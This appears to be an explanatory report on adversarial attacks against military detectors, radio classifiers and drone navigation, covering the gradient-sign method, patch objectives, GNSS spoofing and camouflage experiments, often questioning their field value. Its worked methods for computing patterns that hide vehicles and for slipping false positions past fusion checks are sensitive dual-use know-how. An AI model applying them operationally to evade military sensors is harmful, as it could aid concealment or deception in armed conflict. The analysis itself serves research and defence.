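# Adversarial attacks on military computer vision, radio classification and autonomous navigation

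## How military machines recognise vehicles, signals and position

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output by altering its input. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in aerial images, sort radio signals and steer drones where satellite navigation fails. Early researchers changed every pixel of a photograph by a small calculated amount, which made a classifier that had labelled it correctly label it wrongly. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimated that thousands of papers on the subject appeared between 2013 and 2020. They doubted that many of these apply on a battlefield, because an opponent can seldom directly alter a remote sensor's data. The main dispute is still over how well laboratory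 attacks work in the field.

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian units strike targets with more than 70 systems that rely on AI and computer vision, and a human operator makes the final decision on what to engage. A hypothetical reconnaissance drone flying along a road behind the front has to find trucks in its video, sort the transmissions its receiver picks up, and work out where it is.

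### Trucks in the video

A video frame is a grid of numbers, and an image classifier gives the whole grid one label. A drone also needs to locate objects within the frame, so it carries an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector produces many boxes, most with scores close to zero, so the operator or manufacturer sets a threshold and the software reports only the boxes that score above it.

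Suppose a detector labels three objects in one frame as "truck": a truck on the road with a score of 0.91, a truck half under trees with 0.42 and a rectangular shadow with 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator sees only the first truck. At 0.3, the operator sees both trucks and the shadow. A threshold of 0.4 would separate the trucks from the shadow here but might fail in the next frame. Unless someone has checked the scores against results, they should not be treated as probabilities, because detections scored 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten. To hide a truck, an attacker only needs to lower its score to just below the threshold.

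Detectors learn from large numbers of labelled examples. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a collection of 5 million annotated battlefield frames. The ministry's developers used it to train a detector that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets. That figure comes without a false detection rate, so readers can't tell where the detection threshold is set or how many false detections operators have to check.

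Video also gives the detector many chances to identify the same vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attack that worked in 99% of frames would still leave a correct identification every 3.3 seconds, or one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second. They thought this was enough for software to build a track. The figure is reasonable as an average, but neighbouring frames look alike, so successes and failures tend to come in runs, and the vehicle could go unidentified for much longer.

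### Signals in the receiver

A radio receiver measures the incoming wave millions of times a second and stores each measurement, or sample, as a pair of numbers, the in-phase part I and the quadrature part Q. A recording of N samples is a table with two rows and N columns. Each pair can also be converted to the wave's strength, √(I² + Q²), and its phase, the angle of the point (I, Q). *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses strength and phase as a model's input.

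Modulation is how a transmitter encodes data on its carrier wave. In QPSK, for example, the transmitter shifts the wave's phase among four positions, each representing two bits. 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of strength and phase, each representing four bits. A protocol is the wider set of rules that a whole system follows, such as Wi-Fi or the mobile-phone standard LTE. Both use QPSK and 16-QAM at times, so identifying the modulation is not enough to identify the protocol.

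A modulation classifier infers the encoding from the samples, and a protocol classifier infers the system. Modulation classification helps to identify threat signals in electronic warfare, as *Deep Learning for Multi-Antenna Modulation Recognition of Radio Signals* (2026) notes, and is also a step towards recovering the transmitted bits. Signals intelligence agencies sorted signals in similar ways long before neural networks. They keep databases of which stations use which frequencies, and the textbook chapter *Electronic and Information Warfare* describes how analysts can recognise an individual transmitter by the shape of its signal as it switches on. Older classifiers used features that experts chose by hand. Neural networks generally do better on noisy signals, but they need large labelled datasets. These are hard to collect from an enemy's transmitters, since *Modulation Consistency-based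 Contrastive Learning for Self-Supervised Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) calls such datasets costly and often unavailable where the transmitters do not cooperate.

Civilian training datasets can be narrow. *Transmitter Identification and Protocol Categorization in Shared Spectrum via Multi-Task RF Classification* (2025) uses 120 recordings from four base stations, made on two days. Each recording holds 3 million samples, or about half a second of radio at the stated sampling rates. The protocol classifier can output only Wi-Fi, 4G or 5G. A network of this type usually converts its raw outputs into scores that add up to one, so a high score means only that one label ranked above the others on the list. Unless the designers have added a way to reject the input, the classifier will label a military data link as Wi-Fi, 4G or 5G.

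### The drone's own position

A satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, such as a GPS unit, times signals from at least four satellites and calculates its position from the delays. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which the navigation unit adds up from a known starting point to estimate position. They need no outside signal, but their errors grow over time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten. A camera can supply a third estimate. In the Ukrainian systems, software finds the position without GPS, by day and by night, by comparing the terrain and landmarks below the aircraft with stored maps.

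Sensor fusion combines these readings into one estimate, and the usual principle is to trust each reading in proportion to its precision. For two position readings x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If a drone's inertial reading is 0 metres with a typical error of 30, and its satellite reading is 60 metres with a typical error of 10, the satellite reading gets nine tenths of the weight and the combined estimate is 54 metres. This weighting is sensible when the satellite signal is genuine, but a false signal moves the estimate most of the way to the false position. Designers therefore add checks that discard a reading too far from the prediction, commonly more than three times the expected spread. Here the expected spread of the difference is about 32 metres, which puts the limit at about 95 metres, so a false reading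 60 metres away would pass.

### Missed, invented and mistaken

An attacker may want any of three errors from a detector or classifier.

| Error | In images | In radio |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: no detection of a real object | The truck under the trees scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.5 | A faint transmission goes into the log as background noise |
| Invented: a detection of nothing real | The shadow on the road gets a box and the label "truck" | Interference from a faulty generator goes into the log as a radio link |
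| Mistaken: the wrong class for a real object | A Jeep gets the label "building" | A military data link gets the label "Wi-Fi" |

The Jeep example comes from a real trial, in which Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone. One of their three detectors often labelled it a building even when no attack was under way. Testers have to measure the effect of any attack against ordinary errors like this. When printed patterns were in view, detectors also reported the one vehicle as two separate objects, an outcome that doesn't fit the table well. Testers normally count a box as correct if it overlaps the true outline by some minimum, often half. The same split Jeep may therefore count as one correct detection and one invented object, or as one missed vehicle and two invented ones.

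Missed detections hide a unit. False detections use up the time of the people who review them, possibly until they stop using the system. In misclassification, an attacker may want any wrong class or one particular wrong class. *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems* (DelVecchio, 2020), a thesis on radio classifiers, illustrates the difference with a model that reads handwritten digits. Getting the model to read a 5 as any other digit is much easier than getting it to read the 5 as an 8. Passing off a military signal as civilian is the harder kind of task because it requires a particular wrong class.

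### Five ways to cause an error

Reports of machines misled in war often run together things that work differently and call for different remedies.

An attacker can use a model to calculate which change to an input will do the most damage to the output, then deliver that change. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Attacks on cameras usually use an adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern. Attacks on radio usually inject noise, a weak signal shaped to change a classifier's output.

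A model's output is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, which engineers call out of distribution. High-contrast dazzle paint can make a truck such an input, as Todd Humphreys explains in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), even if nobody designed the stripes to fool a model. Radio signals can be out of distribution without any attacker. *RFPrompt*, a 2026 paper on adapting a large radio model, uses recordings affected by echoes, interference and imperfect hardware as its main out-of-distribution test.

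A physical decoy is a false object, such as an inflatable tank, placed where a sensor will record it. A detector that classifies the decoy as the real object may be working as its designers intended.

Noise jamming overwhelms a wanted signal so that the receiver cannot use it, while spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver treats as genuine. A jammed navigation receiver usually loses its position, which a drone's software can detect, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a wrong position.

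In 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid over their wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose, but it is weaker evidence than that, because Moore was giving an example in a discussion of training data and reported no test. If the weapon carries a trained model, the tyres fit best under unfamiliar appearance, since the bomber is real, which rules out a decoy, and nothing suggests that anyone computed the tyres' layout. Some missile seekers instead compare the scene with a stored image, and tyres may defeat those by breaking up the aircraft's heat pattern, as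 The War Zone argued in *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*. If the tyres were there to absorb blast, as other observers suggested, they belong under none of the five headings. The bomber silhouettes painted on the tarmac nearby are decoys.

In other cases, the category depends on how someone chose the change. A metal corner reflector makes a bright spot in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes gathered along a flight path. A reflector placed beside a vehicle by rule of thumb is clutter. Zhang and colleagues also calculated, in simulation, the positions that would most increase a detector's error, and a reflector placed that way is part of a computed attack. In the Second World War, the Allies had German speakers pose as controllers and send night fighters confusing instructions. *Electronic and Information Warfare* covers this under jamming,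 but by the definitions above it is spoofing aimed at a pilot.

A computed change can reduce a model's accuracy less than plain static does. In a test on recorded speech, Zhang and colleagues found that a computed change cut a speaker-identification model's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while static cut it to 56%. The comparison somewhat favours static, because the computed change was designed against a model that transcribes speech, not one that identifies speakers.

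### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including the value of every parameter. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, and commonly trains a substitute model and computes the attack on that. The attack transfers if it also works against the target model.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They attacked a small image classifier that correctly labelled 73% of clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs in ten classes. An attacker with complete knowledge cut accuracy to 8%, and one who had the training data and the model's design, but not its parameters, cut it to 10%. Accuracy fell to 16% when the attacker had only the data, to 15% with only the design, and to 18% when the attacker had neither and guessed the design wrongly. Blurring this last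 attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised accuracy only to 20%.

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even the attacker without knowledge of the model had brought its accuracy close to chance. Keeping the model secret raised its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points. But the test favoured the attacker, who could alter every pixel of the stored picture, and results will vary from case to case, according to the paper. The test gives no reason to expect an attack to transfer as well from a painted panel to an unknown military detector half a kilometre away.

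### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can prove that an attack exists or cannot exist for a given model and a given limit on changes to the input, but not that anyone can carry it out in practice. Researchers control everything in experiments on stored images or recordings, which allows exact comparison but leaves out distance, weather and the opponent's choice of viewpoint. Field trials include these, but with few vehicles, few sites and detectors that the researchers picked themselves. In the Jeep trial, patterns that cut detection almost to zero when inserted digitally stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet. Over-the-air radio tests similarly include the echoes and timing effects that can spoil a carefully shaped signal, though a short link in a quiet building does not reproduce conditions at a contested front. Wartime observation shows what armies think is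 worth doing and how quickly the other side responds, but a photograph of a striped truck does not show how many drones failed to find it, and both sides have reasons to mislead. Legal analysis can establish which deceptions are lawful, but not whether they work.

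## Theory: why a small computed change can reverse a classification

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output if they all push the output in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a linear classifier detects trucks in images of 1,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a truck if the total is above zero. One picture of a truck scores 0.6. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. The score falls to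 −0.4, and the classifier no longer reports a truck.

If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each pixel's change by coin toss, the contributions are just as large but nearly cancel. Their sum is typically about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03, positive or negative, so the score stays near 0.6.

With n inputs, weights of size m and a change of ε to each input, changes whose signs match those of the weights move the score by εmn, compared with about εm√n for random signs. Matching the signs makes the change √n times as effective, which is about 32 times in this example and about 390 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues applied a matched change to a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, which is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits.

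Printed patterns are garish for the same reason. An attacker who controls only 100 of the 1,000 pixels has to change each by 1.0, the full range from black to white, to move the score by 1.0.

### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel because it passes the input through many layers with non-linear steps between them. But near any one picture, its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes, acts much like a set of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep networks close to linear to make them easy to train, and that this also makes them easy to attack.

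Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that, for a linear classifier with n input values, random noise has to be roughly √n times as large as the smallest effective change before it alters the answer. They showed that the same holds for a non-linear classifier if its decision boundary, the surface where two classes score equally, is nearly flat. Their measurements on deep networks closely matched this prediction. They also found that an attacker confined to a random 1% of the possible directions needs a change only about ten times the minimum.

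The assumption that the network's output is linear around the picture does not hold for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tracked how a network's output varies along a straight line from a picture to its attacked version, and found more bends along that line than in a random direction. This result is compatible with a nearly flat boundary, because the score can change unevenly on the way to one. The linear formula therefore can't be relied on for the exact size of change that a deep network will tolerate.

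### The gradient-sign method

For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the signs of the weights with the signs of the gradient:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that training reduces and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which to change each value in x to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value changes by exactly ε. The attacked input is x + η. On handwritten digits, this single step caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. Zhang and colleagues used the same method in their test of what an attacker needs to know.

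Neural networks are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the input changes. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and bringing the altered input back within the permitted range whenever it leaves. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) applies both single-step and multi-step attacks to radio modulation classifiers, where the usual limit is on the total power of the injected noise.

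To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with the chosen class and reverses the sign, so that the step lowers the loss for that class. This is harder than causing any error, because the chosen class may score too far below the correct one. Suppose a model gives a picture of a truck scores of 2.0 for truck, 1.4 for bus and 0.2 for building, and the permitted change can shift the gap between any two scores by at most 1.0. The attacker can make the model answer "bus", which trails "truck" by 0.6, but not "building", which trails it by 1.8.

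Some classes are also easier to reach than others. Goodfellow and colleagues took images of pure noise and altered each in a single step towards a chosen class. The network classified the altered images as the chosen class every time for frog and truck, but only 24.7% of the time for airplane. Hiding a truck from a detector is closer to the easy case, because the attacker doesn't need the detector to output a particular wrong class.

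### Why attacks transfer

An attack computed on the first linear model also works on a second one with weights of the same size, to the extent that the signs of their weights agree. If 75% of the signs agree, the attack moves the second model's score by 0.5 instead of 1.0. If 60% agree, it moves the score by 0.2, which is still about six times the typical effect of random signs. At 50%, the attack is no better than random signs.

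Goodfellow and colleagues thought that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. In their test, when a deep network and a linear model both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a much less linear model both misread one, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed the similarity to the data. Pictures contain faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small change can reverse, and models learn them because training favours any pattern that helps predict the class. To show this, they changed training pictures slightly so that a model took each for another class, then relabelled them with that class, so that every label looked wrong to a person. A new model trained only on these pictures still classified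 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 10% for guessing. Network designs that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original model, as the explanation predicts.

A more recent account attributes this vulnerability to overlap between the concepts a network stores. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so activating one concept partly activates others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could control this overlap. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the training data left the arrangement of concepts to chance, compared with 98% when correlations in the data gave every network nearly the same arrangement. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded against networks with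 enough dimensions to represent every concept without overlap.

That last result is hard to extend beyond toy networks. In image classifiers with ten classes, overlap predicted the pattern of an attack well when the researchers restricted the classes to two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when they allowed ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which also favours overlap, acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted.

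These accounts all predict that transfer depends on how alike two models are. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that it depends on the pairing of source and target, and warns that a failed transfer may only mean the attacker chose an unsuitable source. An attacker can make transfer more likely by computing the change on a model trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training). According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), these changes transfer more widely because they alter broad, meaningful parts of the picture instead of details peculiar to one model. This fits poorly with the idea that brittle patterns explain most transfer. Making an unknown model output a chosen class remains much harder than causing any error, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) notes.

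An attacker seldom knows how similar a substitute model is to the military detector under attack. Two armies that film different vehicles with different cameras will probably train less similar models than two laboratories that download the same public pictures.

### The objective for a printable patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, wrote down what an adversarial patch should achieve in order to hide a person. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use the same three terms for cars seen from above. Starting from random colours, a computer adjusts the pattern to make this total as small as possible:

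L = L_obj + α L_nps + β L_tv

L_obj is the highest object score that the detector gives to any box. The attacker has to lower the highest score rather than the average because one box above the threshold is enough for a detection. The detector that Thys and colleagues attacked gives each box a score for whether it contains an object and separate scores for the object's class. In tests on stored pictures, the detector still found 26% of people when patterns lowered the object score, and 78% when they lowered only the score for "person". Attacking the class score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else, and one pattern computed against both scores looked like a teddy bear. A pattern like that is less likely to work on a detector that has no class for teddy bears.

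L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot make. For each pixel p of the pattern, the computer finds the nearest colour c in a list C of printable ones, and adds up the distances:

L_nps = Σ min |p − c|, with c in C

L_tv penalises abrupt changes between a pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

L_tv = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

The factors α and β set how heavily the two penalties weigh against the main aim. Woo and Lee varied the smoothness penalty for a pattern laid around a car. The pattern cut object scores by an average of 33% without the penalty, 81% with a light penalty and 47% with the heaviest, which had faded the pattern to nearly one colour. They used stored images, so printing can't explain the benefit. A more likely reason is that very fine detail disappears when the software shrinks the pattern to fit the picture.

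### Why the attacker averages over angles, sizes and lighting

In the linear example, each change matches the weight of one pixel. If the camera moves slightly, the changes fall on other pixels with other weights, and the effect can drop from 1.0 to as little as 0.03, the same as for changes with random signs. If the lighting halves the pattern's contrast, it also halves the effect. From further away, neighbouring light and dark cells blend into grey.

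Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included these variations in the calculation. They chose a range T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness, and looked for the altered object x′ that maximises

E[log P(y_target | t(x′))], averaged over t drawn from T,

while keeping the average visible difference from the original small. At each step the computer draws new random views and adjusts the object to do well across them. The researchers printed a turtle this way. In 100 photographs from many angles, a classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82, made some other error in 16 and was right in 2. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso did so in 59 photographs out of 100.

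Making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change. A pattern that works well on average can still fail from particular views, and the opponent chooses the view.

It is unclear whether adding more conditions helps. Woo and Lee report that including rain, fog and snow in the averaging weakened their patterns. For a pattern on the car's roof, the average cut in object scores fell from 73% to 54%. But the roof pattern computed for weather as well did more to reduce average precision, an overall measure of a detector's accuracy, which fell from 56.2% to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for the ordinary roof pattern.

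### Why dazzle paint is different

Nobody computes dazzle paint against a model, so its stripes match the signs of the weights only by chance. If the paint works, it does so by changing the pixels by a large amount. In the linear example, random changes of 1.0 to every pixel typically move the score by about 0.3, ten times as far as random changes of 0.1, but they are as likely to raise it as to lower it. A painter working without the model therefore can't tell whether the stripes will make the software more or less likely to classify a truck as a truck.

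Theory also gives a reason to distrust the confidence score on such an input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a common type of network built from linear pieces, confidence in some class approaches 100% as one keeps scaling up almost any input. They point out that the theorem doesn't directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a maximum.

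Goodfellow and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they fed random noise to a network trained on small photographs. The network gave more than 50% confidence to some class for 93.4% of the noise images. Almost half of these false answers were "frog" and none were "truck". The network's training determined its errors, so nobody could have predicted them from the noise alone.

Detectors respond less strongly to a limited area of noise. In the test by Thys and colleagues, the detector found 87% of people with a patch of random noise, but only 26% with the best computed patch. In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern on the car's roof cut average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, so an uncomputed pattern can also substantially impair detection, perhaps partly because it covers the car. Random noise only roughly approximates broad painted stripes.

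The opponent can also design the classifier to handle unfamiliar inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class for them and proves that confidence in the ordinary classes cannot grow without limit far from the training data. A striped truck might then be classified as "unknown", which could draw a person's attention to it.

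### What theory leaves unsettled

The mathematics measures an attack by how much it changes the numbers that reach the model, not by how difficult or expensive that change is to make. An attacker without the opponent's training data has to collect and label a substitute set, and Zhang and colleagues judged that ordinary ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the output. That limit is also in pixel values rather than square metres of painted panel, so it doesn't show how difficult or expensive an attack would be either.

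Viewing distance matters because it changes the number of pixels a panel fills. A panel that fills 40 by 40 pixels at 100 metres fills 10 by 10 at 400 metres, and in the linear model its greatest possible effect falls sixteenfold. The truck also shrinks in the image, so there is less evidence of it to outweigh, and the formula does not show which effect is larger.

The worst-case calculation also treats the model as fixed, but its owner can respond to an attack by retraining it, changing the camera or sending a person to look. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing a software update takes hours. They did not estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck and on how often someone checks the results.

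## Experiments on stored images: vehicles missed or taken for something else

In most experiments on hiding military equipment from detectors, researchers digitally paste a computed pattern onto the aircraft or vehicles in stored photographs and run a detector on the pictures before and after. This makes it easy to test hundreds of pictures and to compare the pattern with a control, such as random noise in the same place.

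Papers on these experiments usually report average precision, which combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%. Mean average precision is the average of these scores across several object classes. Neither figure is the share of vehicles found. Mean average precision falls when a detector misses a tank, but also when it draws an accurate box around the tank and labels it a howitzer.

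### Patches on aircraft

A large aircraft is hard to cover with a net, so a small pattern that hides all of it would be useful. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues computed such patches against YOLOv2, an early fast detector, with full access to the model. They computed each patch on 2,200 overhead pictures from DOTA, a public collection, and tested it on 850 others.

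A patch one tenth as wide and as high as the box around the aircraft cut average precision from 100% to 37.8%. Random noise of the same size left it at 94.0%, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern. A patch twice as wide and high cut average precision to 5.6%, but noise of that size also cut it to 52.3%. The large patch was much less effective beside the aircraft, where average precision was 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise. The starting score was 100% because the researchers counted everything the detector found in the clean pictures as correct, so the results leave out any aircraft it missed in those pictures.

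Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, objected that the larger patches extended beyond the aircraft and were easy to see. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, again with full access to the model. Their less visible patches cut mean average precision from 99.99% to 6.71%, while plain white or black patches cut it to about 69%. But they computed a separate patch for each of only five photographs, so their result is little evidence that a patch would work on other photographs. The test on 850 unseen pictures is much better evidence that one pattern can work on many aircraft.

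### Patterns that cover a whole vehicle

Trucks and tanks are smaller than aircraft, and their crews can paint the whole surface. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), the first method for computing vehicle camouflage used a network trained to imitate a simulator and a detector together. The method then searched for the pattern with the lowest detection score predicted by the network. Simulators make it easy to check many viewpoints. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests its patterns at eight elevation angles and every two degrees around the vehicle, for a total of 1,440 directions. It computes the patterns using YOLOv3, a detector from 2018.

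In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) studied how well attacks work when the pattern also has to be practical. They computed patterns for cars seen from above, against three detectors at once and with full access to all three. They then tested the patterns in two renderers: one simple enough to pass gradients back from the detector to the paint, and Blender, which reproduces light more realistically. The success rate below is the share of previously detected vehicles that the detectors missed once the pattern was applied, minus any vehicles they detected only with the pattern.

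| Pattern | Success in the simple renderer | Success in Blender |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Windows left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks of about 15 cm | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Blocks, five background colours, windows clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |

In the more realistic Blender images, the success rate of the pattern without limits fell by about a quarter, while that of the most practical pattern rose from 12.7% to 44.6%. Random blocks also did better in Blender, so part of that rise did not come from how the pattern was computed. Success rates in one renderer evidently don't reliably predict those in another, and real photographs differ from both renderers' images.

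The detectors were also weak. They were trained on rendered vehicles and scored between 50% and 63% on real photographs, while detectors trained on photographs scored above 80%. Changing the bodywork instead of the paint reached 78.9% in Blender, but the researchers considered the necessary changes too large to be practical.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs instead of rendering them. They trained it to make each vehicle resemble its surroundings and score low with a known detector. On 728 aerial pictures from New Zealand, this lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 98.3% to 18.3%. Matching the vehicles to a typical feature of the scene, such as a field or trees, lowered it to 27.5%. Two kinds of patch on the same cars left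 it at 89.2% and 96.5%. Each pixel in these pictures covers 12.5 cm, so a car is only about 36 pixels long and a patch on it has little room for detail.

The generator makes a new pattern for every picture, though, whereas a painted vehicle has the same pattern from every viewpoint. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes of view. Part of the effect may be ordinary camouflage, since a car the colour of the field around it is harder for anyone to see.

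### Newer detectors and vision-language models

Patterns computed on one detector often work on newer ones. Patterns that Fang and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN cut the average precision of YOLOv8 on the aerial pictures from 95.4% to 19.3%. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports a similar test with rendered people instead of vehicles. Its patterns look like military splinter camouflage and use fixed sets of colours. Average precision was 70% with random patterns in the same colours, and 26% with the best pattern computed on one version of YOLOv10. Across YOLO versions 9 to 12, the average loss was about 37 percentage points, but the most resistant model lost only 18.

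Results conflict for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Fang and colleagues asked such models whether a picture contained a vehicle. Adversarial patterns computed on Faster R-CNN, without access to the vision-language models, lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 10.7% on aerial pictures and from 87.5% to 31.8% on everyday photographs.

*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) found nearly the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned vision-language models for three driving tasks and tested them on attacks not seen in training, including a whole-vehicle camouflage. The models' performance fell by less than 8% on average, while that of ordinary networks fell by between 33% and 74%.

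Several differences could explain this. The fine-tuned models had been trained on the exact task they were tested on, and road cameras capture cars from much closer than aerial ones. The 8% is also an average over road signs, lane-keeping and vehicle detection, so it doesn't show how well the models resisted the camouflage alone. A model that resists existing attacks may also still be vulnerable to one computed for it. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single pattern, computed for such driving models, that disturbs their perception, prediction and planning. It is too early to rely on a vision-language model to check a detector's output.

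### What the attacker has to know

Even the attacks that transferred began with full access to some detector. In the classifier test by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with no knowledge of the model did almost as much damage as one with full knowledge. Accuracy fell from 73% to 18% in the first case and to 8% in the second. Each attacker made 10,000 altered pictures that the classifier had not seen.

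CIFAR-10 contains about 60,000 pictures of everyday objects such as dogs, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 pixels square and shows one object, so the classifier doesn't have to search for it. The classifier must also choose one of ten labels. An attack can make it mislabel the object but can't make it miss the object, which is the more important failure when someone is hiding a vehicle.

The pictures are also very alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why the attacker without knowledge did so well, because a substitute trained on such pictures may closely resemble the target. The attacker who had the data but not the design still trained a smaller network of the same general kind. The target was simple because the researchers had to train many copies of it. Public models for CIFAR-10 are much more accurate.

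The test used only blurring to simulate how two armies' pictures would differ. Secrecy may therefore protect a military detector by more than the ten percentage points measured. The test of camouflage patterns across YOLO versions has a similar weakness, because all of those detectors were trained on the same public photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the owner could do after a leak, such as switching to a reserve model. With the training data split three ways, each reserve model was 10% to 12% accurate under the attack made without knowledge, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels in a way the attacker couldn't copy made the attacks much weaker but also lowered the model's accuracy by 20%.

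### Hidden from software, visible to people

A brightly coloured panel may hide a truck from a detector but reveal it to anyone who looks at the picture, and software can look for the panel too. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a detector to find ten patches from earlier research in satellite pictures. It achieved an F1 score of 0.999 out of a possible 1. Like average precision, F1 falls with both missed objects and false detections.

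He then computed 24 new patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone, a public set of drone photographs, with full access to the vehicle detector. On average, the patches cut the detector's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained on ten of the new patches, found the patches with an average score of 0.68. An opponent who looked for patches could therefore find most of the patched vehicles more easily than unpatched ones. Large, opaque patches disturbed the vehicle detector most and were also the easiest to find.

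Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. They cut the vehicle score to 0.25 and 0.38, and the patch detector rarely found them (scores of 0.13 and 0.12). Van Etten thought this was largely because they looked unlike the ten patches the detector was trained on. If so, the advantage would last only until the opponent added similar patches to the training set. Many of his other patches were partly transparent, which is easy in software but on a real vehicle would require blending the pattern into the existing paint.

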